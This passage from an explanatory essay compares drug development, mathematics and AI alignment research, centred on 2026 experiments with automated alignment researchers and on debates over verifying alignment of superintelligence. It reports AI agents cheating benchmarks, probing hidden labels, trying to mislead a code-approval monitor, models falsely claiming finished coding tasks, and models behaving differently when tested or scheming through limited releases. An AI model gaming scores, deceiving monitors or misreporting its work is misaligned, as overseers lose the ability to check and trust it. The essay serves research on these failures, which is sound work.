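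Insilico then tested rentosertib in 71 patients in China and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Doctors gave patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks and measured how much air they could force out after a deep breath. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. This is encouraging because existing drugs only slow the decline. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and the groups were small. The difference between the two groups was about 119 millilitres, and combining their published margins of error gives an uncertainty of about 130 either way, so chance could explain it. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

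The 18 months and the 98 millilitres are evidence of different things. The 18 months show that AI can shorten the work before human trials. If a drug normally takes 12 years, five of them before human trials, and AI cuts those five years to two, the drug arrives after nine years. That is a real benefit to patients who need it, but shortening the early work does not prevent the expensive failures in human trials.

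Two other results show how much depends on knowing the right target. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists designed with extensive help from physics software and machine learning, succeeded in two late-stage trials. Doctors could already prescribe another drug that acts on the same protein, so the task was to find a good molecule rather than a new cause of disease. Recursion, an American company, used AI to analyse images of cells and picked an existing compound to treat a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. Early scans of patients looked promising, but longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the project in May 2025.

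### Can AI improve the tests?

Scannell thinks AI tools are extremely useful but the wilder predictions about them are preposterous. In Scannell's view, anyone who expects AI to transform drug research should explain why it will do what DNA sequencing, x-ray crystallography and genetically modified mice did not. Researchers have used earlier versions of many of today's computational tools for years. Scannell told Lubroth that in much of biology the supply of data, rather than the quality of the algorithms, limits those tools, and that producing new data is often slow.

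The type of data matters as well as the amount. Scannell suspects that many of the first AI drug companies chose laboratory tests for ease of automation rather than for how well they reflected disease in patients, repeating the drug industry's mistake of the 1990s. Training AI on data from a poor biological model "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

Optimists can reply that nobody has to train AI on poor models, and that if better tests are worth so much, people should use capable AI to build them. Amodei expects AI to help with this. Scannell partly agrees, and is enthusiastic about companies that start with realistic biology or human data and then use AI to get more out of it. Scannell advises some of these companies. In the earlier illustration, testing ten times as many candidates raised the expected value of the best one by 19 percent. If the test's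 correlation with patients' outcomes also rose from 0.4 to 0.5, the gain would be 49 percent.

It is a good reply, but someone still has to find out whether the new test is better by comparing its predictions with what happens to patients. The records of old trials may be enough for a few diseases, and AI could work through them quickly, but if every drug for a disease has failed, there are no successes to compare with.

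Scannell also doubts that the difficulty is entirely scientific. When American factories first adopted electricity, many replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. Productivity hardly changed until owners rebuilt their factories over the next 20 or 30 years to deliver power to each workstation. Scannell, who took the comparison from David Shaywitz, suspects that many AI drug companies have only replaced the engine. If AI makes one stage of research cheap, the firms that control the remaining bottlenecks may also charge more, so the system improves little overall.

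### How far the comparison can be trusted

AI seems to have transformed mathematics, where tests are cheap, and to have done much less so far for drug development, where they are expensive, but the drug results come from older AI. Insilico chose rentosertib as a candidate in early 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and published its trial in 2025, about six years after the project began. A project that starts now and keeps to the same schedule will report comparable results in about 2032. The systems that solved famous problems in 2026 have not had time to produce results in patients, so the drug record is poor evidence of how useful they will be.

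AI may also have become better at mathematics because answers are easy to check. A company can give a model a million problems with known answers, mark its attempts automatically and reward the successful ones, but it can't do this with a million treatments for Alzheimer's disease. The gap between the two fields may therefore come partly from how capable AI is in each, as well as from how much each field gains from that capability.

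Even so, the mathematical result is unusually informative. In 2026 the supply of good mathematical thinking grew, while mathematics departments acquired no new equipment, journals did not change how they choose papers, and no government tripled the field's budget. Problems that people had failed to solve for decades were then solved within months. This is strong evidence that thinking had been the binding constraint on solving known problems. It also counts against the idea that the remaining problems were too hard, since how hard a problem is depends on who is working on it.

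In drug development, the evidence shows only that AI has made the early stages faster, which does not by itself make a candidate more likely to help patients. It is still unknown whether more capable systems can choose better targets, and the six years it takes to find out would slow progress however talented the researchers were. Protein structure prediction was more like mathematics in this respect, because laboratories had already made the slow measurements that AlphaFold needed.

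## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

A computer can score attempts at some alignment problems within about an hour, which makes these problems more like mathematics than drug development. In 2026 Anthropic twice gave such problems to automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments. People attempted the same problems, so the results give some idea of what a sudden increase in research labour can achieve.

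### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model stands in for the human supervisor. The weak model labels examples and gets some wrong. The researchers look for a way to train a stronger model on those labels without teaching it the mistakes.

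In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the task of judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A method scores 0 if the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80 percent, a method that brings it to 75 percent scores (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75.

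Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit as many answers as they liked and see the score each time. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Testing the methods on other tasks is a better check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code, about twice the human result for code. The next best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4,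 a much larger commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one method in one way, and suspect that a better attempt might have worked.

The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it and ignore the teacher. Others found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

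### Ten measurable failures

Wen and colleagues recommended that later experiments use several datasets and test the results on new ones. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this for ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
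| Deception | Says something it "knows" is false when under pressure |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Describes people differently because of their group |
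| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing it |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the published research, and then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the others' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Before training, a monitoring program checked the code because the rules forbade using benchmark questions or copying answers from a more capable model.

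Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on three to five benchmarks that measured its failure. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. To check whether the improvement was genuine, Chen and colleagues used a further benchmark that the agents did not know existed. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents new situations and talks to the model, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

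### Safety headroom closed

The main score is the safety headroom closed, the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method removes:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its headroom. To combine several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks means multiplying the three results and taking the cube root. Consider two imaginary methods:

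| Method | Headroom closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 90%, 1% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 40% |

Method A has probably learned something specific to two of the benchmarks, while B has improved the behaviour more generally. A scores higher than B on the ordinary average but lower on the geometric mean, which is zero for any method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved.

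This precaution mattered. When Chen and colleagues let a team improve results on only one prompt injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71 percent of the headroom there, but 2 percent and minus 12 percent on two related benchmarks.

### Results

Anthropic reports that when the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks, they improved all ten behaviours, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the headroom. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and behaviour was better in almost every comparison using Petri. Some hidden benchmarks were fairly similar to the visible ones. For power seeking, for example, the hidden test used different games from the same collection.

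The audits suggest that benchmark scores can overstate how well a method works. On deception, the best method closed 82 percent of the benchmark headroom, but the average audit rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28 percent of the way to 1, the safest possible rating. On prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86 percent of the way. Petri is a harsher test because it rates the worst moment of a conversation, but the large difference between the two failures shows that the benchmarks predict behaviour elsewhere unevenly.

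The checks on general ability were also loose. Instruction-following fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the checks, but ten drops out of ten would rarely happen by chance.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the headroom in a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than companies normally use. The audit covered only the ten failures the agents were trying to fix, so Chen and colleagues warn that the result does not apply to alignment as a whole.

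### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. These researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

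The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which was a severe handicap, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison of people with AI. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. For the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the human ideas.

They also warn that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. Suppose 150 methods each truly close 50 percent of the headroom, but the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best method would then appear to close about 58 percent. The hidden benchmark avoids most of this bias because the agents could not use it to choose their methods.

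Some of the human ideas were good. On deception, Anthropic reports that the average human idea closed 20 percent of the headroom, while the agents averaged 85 percent across several runs. But it puts the agents' best method only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal. Both methods trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it.

Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one idea from a human researcher.

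In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents did about equally well in the 30 runs that began with one of the researchers' ideas and the 30 that did not. The agents still used human research, since every run began with a survey of it, and on sycophancy 98 percent of their methods built on a single published technique. In the earlier weak-to-strong experiment, people had helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

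Cheating was less common than the earlier experiment might suggest. A monitor based on Claude found it in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent retested the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the benchmarks in its training data or tried to mislead the program that approved its code. None of the 39 runs produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. The true number may be higher because the monitor relied partly on agents writing down their intentions, which future models may not do.

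### When more attempts stop helping

Chen and colleagues audited four methods for deception and four for prompt injection, ranging from the worst on the benchmarks to the best. Behaviour in the audits improved greatly from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, but little from the middle to the top. On deception, the middle method did as well as the top one. Once a method does fairly well on the benchmarks, further gains on them may have little to do with behaviour elsewhere. But eight methods are too few to be sure, and the small models may have had no more room to improve.

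Progress also levelled off in larger experiments. Chen and colleagues had 12 agents spend a week improving ten behaviours together in a model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The agents found the winning method in less than four days, and their next 112 submissions were no better. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents found a method that scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests.

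### Labour, judgement and ability

Both experiments show that more research labour can produce progress quickly when people agree on a measure and can apply it repeatedly. This is useful because several of these failures already occur in products that people use. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck will move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good measures. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) counts designing measures as conceptual research, which is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

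The same model did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the programming, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results. They knew an AI had done the work, and two papers are a small sample. However, an OpenAI model failed in much the same way when the experiment was repeated for one of the papers.

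The agents in these projects seem to have lacked judgement about what would answer the question and when to start again. More labour would probably not have rescued the projects, because the agents left over half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

Anthropic suggests that many quick attempts might make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. That may be true when an attempt takes 30 minutes of training, because an agent that can test every idea has much less need to choose well among them. Choosing well mattered in the imaginary field described at the start because laboratories could test only a few ideas. The success of these agents is therefore weak evidence of how much abler researchers could add where few ideas can be tested.

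Neither experiment varied ability while keeping everything else the same. In each main experiment, all the agents ran on the same model, and they differed from the human researchers in speed, number of attempts and knowledge of the literature as well as reasoning ability. A better test would give weaker and stronger models the same number of attempts at the same problem, and let human researchers of differing ability revise their ideas under the same limit.

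## How far alignment resembles these fields

The ten failures that Anthropic's agents reduced in 2026 all had public benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Such research matters most for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Nobody has built such a system, and people who hope to align one disagree about the main obstacle. Some think researchers lack the ability, while others blame the institutions they work in or the lack of a reliable way to check their answers.

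### The first critical try

Much of the disagreement starts from the claim that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith links the phrase to the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Until then, developers who find that a system is misaligned can correct it and try again, but afterwards they might not be able to.

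In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs. One of his examples is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe launched in 1992. Controllers lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve, collected unnoticed in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. A flaw in an AI system might likewise stay hidden until the system was powerful enough for the flaw to matter.

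### The case for abler researchers

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says alignment is far beyond what today's researchers can solve on the first critical try. Yudkowsky and Soares see judgement as the main weakness, because researchers, like the alchemists, cannot reliably tell real understanding from false.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a researcher's confidence in an idea has low predictive validity as a test of whether it will work. They regard this as a human weakness rather than a law of nature. Enhanced researchers would still make mistakes, but might stop being systematically overconfident, to the point where they succeeded whenever they expected to.

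Yudkowsky and Soares would rather enhance human intelligence than ask AI to solve alignment, because they think an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous. Enhanced people would have ordinary human emotions and motives but might still try to seize power, so Yudkowsky and Soares suggest raising their intelligence slowly and choosing people who are visibly altruistic.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence enhancement, argues that extra ability should help people do good more than it helps them do harm. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient takes a surgeon's understanding. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (posted as tsvibt), Benson-Tilsen argues that people who merely want powerful AI can likewise keep trying until something works, but those who want it to be safe may get only one attempt at the version that matters, so they have to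 rely more on theory and foresight. Benson-Tilsen also thinks the world is short of ideas, since nobody knows how to align a superintelligence or how to persuade almost everyone not to build one for a century.

One objection is that many of the additional able people would help build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen accepts this but expects abler developers to see the danger more clearly and stop. Today's developers give little reason to expect this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes company leaders admitting that nobody has adequately solved alignment, yet their companies are still trying to automate the development of more capable AI. Benson-Tilsen could reply that much abler people would find the danger harder to ignore.

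Supporters of enhancement also disagree about which kind of ability is missing. Some emphasise fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems. Others think the main shortage is of technical skill, acquired through years of study. If so, funders could recruit more mathematicians and physicists, or train people for longer, without new biology. Advocates of brain implants reply that learning may be the easiest mental capacity to enhance, so a shortage of skill would make implants more promising. The Olympiad studies cannot settle the disagreement, because a contestant's score reflects both talent and practice.

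Good judgement may be scarce even by ordinary human standards. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly taking over the technical work, leaving people to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which are worth pursuing. On this view, senior researchers who do that well are becoming more valuable, and extra staff to run experiments add less.

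Enhancement may also arrive too late, since Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032.

### When nobody can check the answer

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, think the main difficulty is checking the work. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree whether it was done correctly, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if the criteria are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph shows a bus, even if people cannot say exactly how they can tell. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge, because human approval is then poor evidence that the answer is right.

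Before releasing a new AI system, a developer needs to know how likely it is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Giving the system a chance to do serious harm would test this directly but would be unsafe. Researchers instead run honesty tests, study weaker models and look for warning signs inside the network. They then have to decide how much each result reveals about the new system and combine the results into one estimate.

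That estimate can be badly wrong if the results share an error. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a system is scheming and runs ten studies. Each study would miss a scheming system half the time but would never flag one that was not scheming. If the studies are independent and all ten find nothing, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption and would miss any scheming system. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent, and finding nothing in ninety more studies with the same weakness would barely change it.

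Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' errors to be harder to catch. Developers train AI on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people overlook. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they can produce more work than anyone has time to read. They may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might put "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

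Some evidence suggests that AI systems become less honest as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29 percent of attempts. People can currently catch many of these errors fairly easily. These figures only indirectly support the prediction that people will fail to catch later ones.

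Science usually corrects poor judgement through repeated testing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and they gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this process works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They think alignment may be worse off than either field, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error. The history of the aether also gives some support to the view that ability matters, since physicists needed a remarkable theorist as well as a good experiment.

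One possible solution is to break a difficult judgement into smaller ones. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue until they have narrowed their disagreement to a point that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but they believe nobody yet knows how to combine the smaller judgements when their errors are related.

### The case against institutions

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, the position paper mentioned at the start, blames structural barriers, so on its account more capable AI would not be enough to automate alignment research. The paper is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than its title suggests, since they also reject the plan to have AI solve alignment, partly because they think nobody could tell whether its proposals were safe. They differ from the paper on what to do instead. If institutions are the main obstacle, enhanced people working in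 the same laboratories might face the same barriers.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. Navaie alone assessed the papers, and because the sample was so small, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Even that would be low for a field in which a false claim of safety could be disastrous.

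Competition also leaves less time for human review. As AI agents take over the rest of a project, waiting for a person becomes the slowest step, so a company that wants to stay ahead has a reason to cut human review. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and that people read about 50 of them. Many of the flags may be trivial, and other AI systems filter them first, but even able reviewers cannot object to work they never see.

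Career incentives may also draw researchers away from the hardest questions. *The Field of AI Alignment* gives an invented example of two new researchers. Alice spends months on a deep problem, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI policy. Bob chooses something easier, produces small but visible results and stays. If this is typical, the field gradually fills with people working on tractable questions, whether or not those questions matter. This resembles the argument that scientists who depend on citations avoid risky work.

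Better institutions may require better science. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build an organisation that reliably tells real solutions from false ones. Similarly, slow tests in Alzheimer's research left funders relying on the opinions of established experts.

### Comparison with the other fields

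The table separates the alignment of current systems from that of a future superintelligence, because the two differ in almost every respect.

| Field | Cost and speed of a test | Can researchers observe the true outcome? | Are failures survivable? | Age and size | Do experts recognise a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug development | Years of human trials | Yes, in patients | Yes for society, not always for patients | About 75 years in modern form; very large | Usually, after large trials |
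| Fusion | Years and billions of dollars for a major new machine | Yes | Yes | About 75 years; large national programmes | Yes, once a machine runs |
| Protein structure | Quick and cheap, using structures already measured | Yes | Yes | About 50 years; a few hundred academics in 2018 | Yes |
| Pure mathematics | Usually far less work than finding the proof | Yes | Yes | Over 2,000 years; large | Usually |
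| Alignment of current AI | About an hour for a small model | Partly | So far | Mostly since 2000; small | For some measurable failures |
| Alignment of superintelligence | No direct test yet | Not safely | Perhaps not | Same field | Disputed |

Tests of current systems are fast because researchers can train a small model and score it automatically. Some future tests will need more computing power. If the ordinary way of training large models turned out to produce scheming, for example, researchers would have to try other ways of training them from the start, which takes an enormous amount. Researchers cannot yet test superintelligence because it does not exist.

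The entries on observing the true outcome reflect a conflict between direct and safe feedback. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, originally a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares this conflict to drug testing. Giving the drug to a patient is very informative but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. Companies that only want a more capable AI can get fairly safe and fairly direct feedback by checking whether it scores better or makes more money. Alignment researchers cannot safely release a superintelligence to find out whether it is misaligned.

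Drug companies limit the risk of testing on people by starting with a few volunteers and stopping if something goes wrong. An AI company can also begin with a limited release. But a scheming AI, unlike a drug, might behave well during the limited release in order to be released more widely.

Alignment researchers also have to show that something will not happen. As Navaie notes, a success rate of 99.9 percent would be excellent in most AI research, but the remaining 0.1 percent could include a catastrophe. The design target for commercial aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. To be 95 percent confident that an AI system fails less than once in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion independent uses without a failure. A popular product could supply that many, but they would be good evidence only about the conditions in which people had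 used it. They would show little about a system that had gained new powers or would misbehave only when it had an opportunity.

AI failures have been survivable so far. Pistillo and colleagues mention AI agents that tried to hack government websites and outside companies in 2026, and developers could study those incidents afterwards. The argument about the first critical try concerns whether people would survive the failure of a superintelligence.

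Alignment is a young field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes most thinking on it before 2000 as extremely speculative. The field's size is hard to state because its boundary with ordinary AI research is blurred, but it is clearly far smaller than drug research or mathematics.

Experts can recognise a correct answer more easily in some kinds of alignment research than in others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates empirical from conceptual work. Empirical researchers can run experiments and test predictions, as physicists and biologists do, and sometimes they have a simple score to improve. Conceptual researchers ask, for example, what kinds of danger to expect, or whether a plan for a system that doesn't exist yet would work. They can think and argue about the answer, but they can't confirm it by experiment before people have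 to rely on it. Carlsmith compares this to philosophy and political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences.

Alignment work on measurable failures resembles protein structure prediction, with cheap tests and a fairly clear score, though a benchmark is a less reliable guide than a measured protein structure. Aligning superintelligence is more like developing a drug with doubtful animal models and no human trials. It also resembles fusion research, where physicists could not study a burning plasma until someone built a machine that produced one, but in alignment, building the machine may be the dangerous step.

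### Can better thinking replace the final test?

Even if nobody can repeat the final test, people can still run other tests first, so better thinking does not have to replace testing, as those who favour enhancement infer. Carlsmith's essay on critical tries gives the moon landing as an example of something complicated that worked the first time because engineers had practised in similar situations with lower stakes. Apollo 10 flew almost the whole mission two months earlier without landing. Mars Observer's engineers, by contrast, could not so easily rehearse eleven months of weightlessness on the ground.

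How much alignment researchers can learn in advance depends on how closely weaker AI systems resemble one that is able to take over. Optimists expect a long series of increasingly capable systems, each only slightly different from the last. Pessimists reply that a system able to take over differs from its predecessors in a crucial way, because it could gain something by misbehaving.

The evidence so far gives some support to the pessimists. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish commercial models from models trained to be misaligned. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently during them. Some current tests are therefore poor, but researchers may be able to design better ones.

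If advance testing turns out to be of little use, that severely limits what thinking can achieve. In the two-input model, if V is 0.1, even unlimited thinking raises output only to 0.2. The case for enhancement then requires thinking to substitute for testing much better than the harmonic mean allows.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to general relativity as proof that insight can come before evidence. Yet Einstein had some relevant evidence, including a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit that his theory explained. He also spent much of the last thirty years of his life on a unified theory of physics that never worked, so even ability like his does not guarantee good judgement about one's own ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree, since they want people a step or two beyond Einstein, but then his success is weaker evidence that such people would be reliable.

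Enhancement could help even if thinking cannot replace tests. More capable researchers might design experiments on weak systems that reveal more about strong ones, just as better disease models reveal more about patients. This would raise V as well as T, and would produce results that other people could check along the way.

### Can anyone verify better thinking?

The opposite inference is that without a final test, nobody could tell whether the better thinkers were right. Bowkis and colleagues make a version of this argument about AI, warning that AI's solutions may rely on reasoning people cannot follow. Enhanced humans might eventually cause the same problem.

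However, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Carlsmith points out that anyone who thinks human researchers could solve alignment by themselves already assumes that those researchers would recognise a solution. An enhanced researcher might find an argument that nobody else could have invented but that ordinary experts could follow. A mathematical proof would be the best case, though experts would still have to judge whether its assumptions described a real AI system, much as they have to judge whether a statement entered into Lean is the one they care about.

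People can also judge an argument partly by who produced it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on research problems that people have already solved but the agents have not seen. The same method could test enhanced researchers. If a researcher were confident about 300 such problems and right about all of them, others could be about 95 percent sure that the researcher's error rate on problems of that kind was below 1 percent. That would be far better evidence than an alchemist could offer. But ordinary people would have already solved all 300 problems, and skill at those might not carry over to superintelligence.

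Enhanced people would avoid some of the problems that Bowkis and colleagues expect with AI. Nobody would have trained them on millions of examples to sound convincing, and they would not be copies of one another. Their mistakes would probably look more familiar to human reviewers. But they would still share human biases, and perhaps teachers and assumptions, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

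Verification would therefore be partial, and companies and governments would have to decide whether it was good enough. They may ignore good advice, as drug companies seem to have done when their own specialists doubted a disease model. If they cannot tell good advice from bad, neither more capable researchers nor better institutions would justify going ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments should prepare for a long pause because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

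### Different parts, different constraints

Nobody can settle the dispute with a long-run count like the one behind Eroom's law, because alignment has had only a couple of decades of sustained work and has no agreed unit of progress. The problem also changes as AI improves. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable systems to have more ways of misbehaving, so researchers could become more productive every year and still fall behind.

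A single figure would combine kinds of work with different limits. Anthropic says progress on measurable failures still depends on how much time human researchers have to propose a method, run the experiment and check the result. Its agents' success with benchmarks suggests that more labour does help with such failures. Conceptual work may be limited by a shortage of good judgement or of ways to recognise it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a similar point about AI research in general from two of the researchers interviewed, who thought AI could easily generate plenty of ideas and that the challenge would be to tell the good ones from the bad.

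Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that progress on empirical work can help with the rest of alignment research. Large numbers of automated researchers could test methods of supervising AI, study what happens inside models and look for signs of scheming, which would make it easier to decide which conceptual work to trust. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful because even experiments that seem clear-cut involve many judgement calls. For example, an agent that searches for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and what counts as an instance of them.

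Conceptual questions can also become empirical. Researchers debated for years whether an AI might pretend to share its developers' goals, and models are now capable enough for them to test this. If more questions become testable, experiments may replace some of the work that now depends on judgement alone. But the most informative experiments will require more capable AI systems, whose failures may do more damage.
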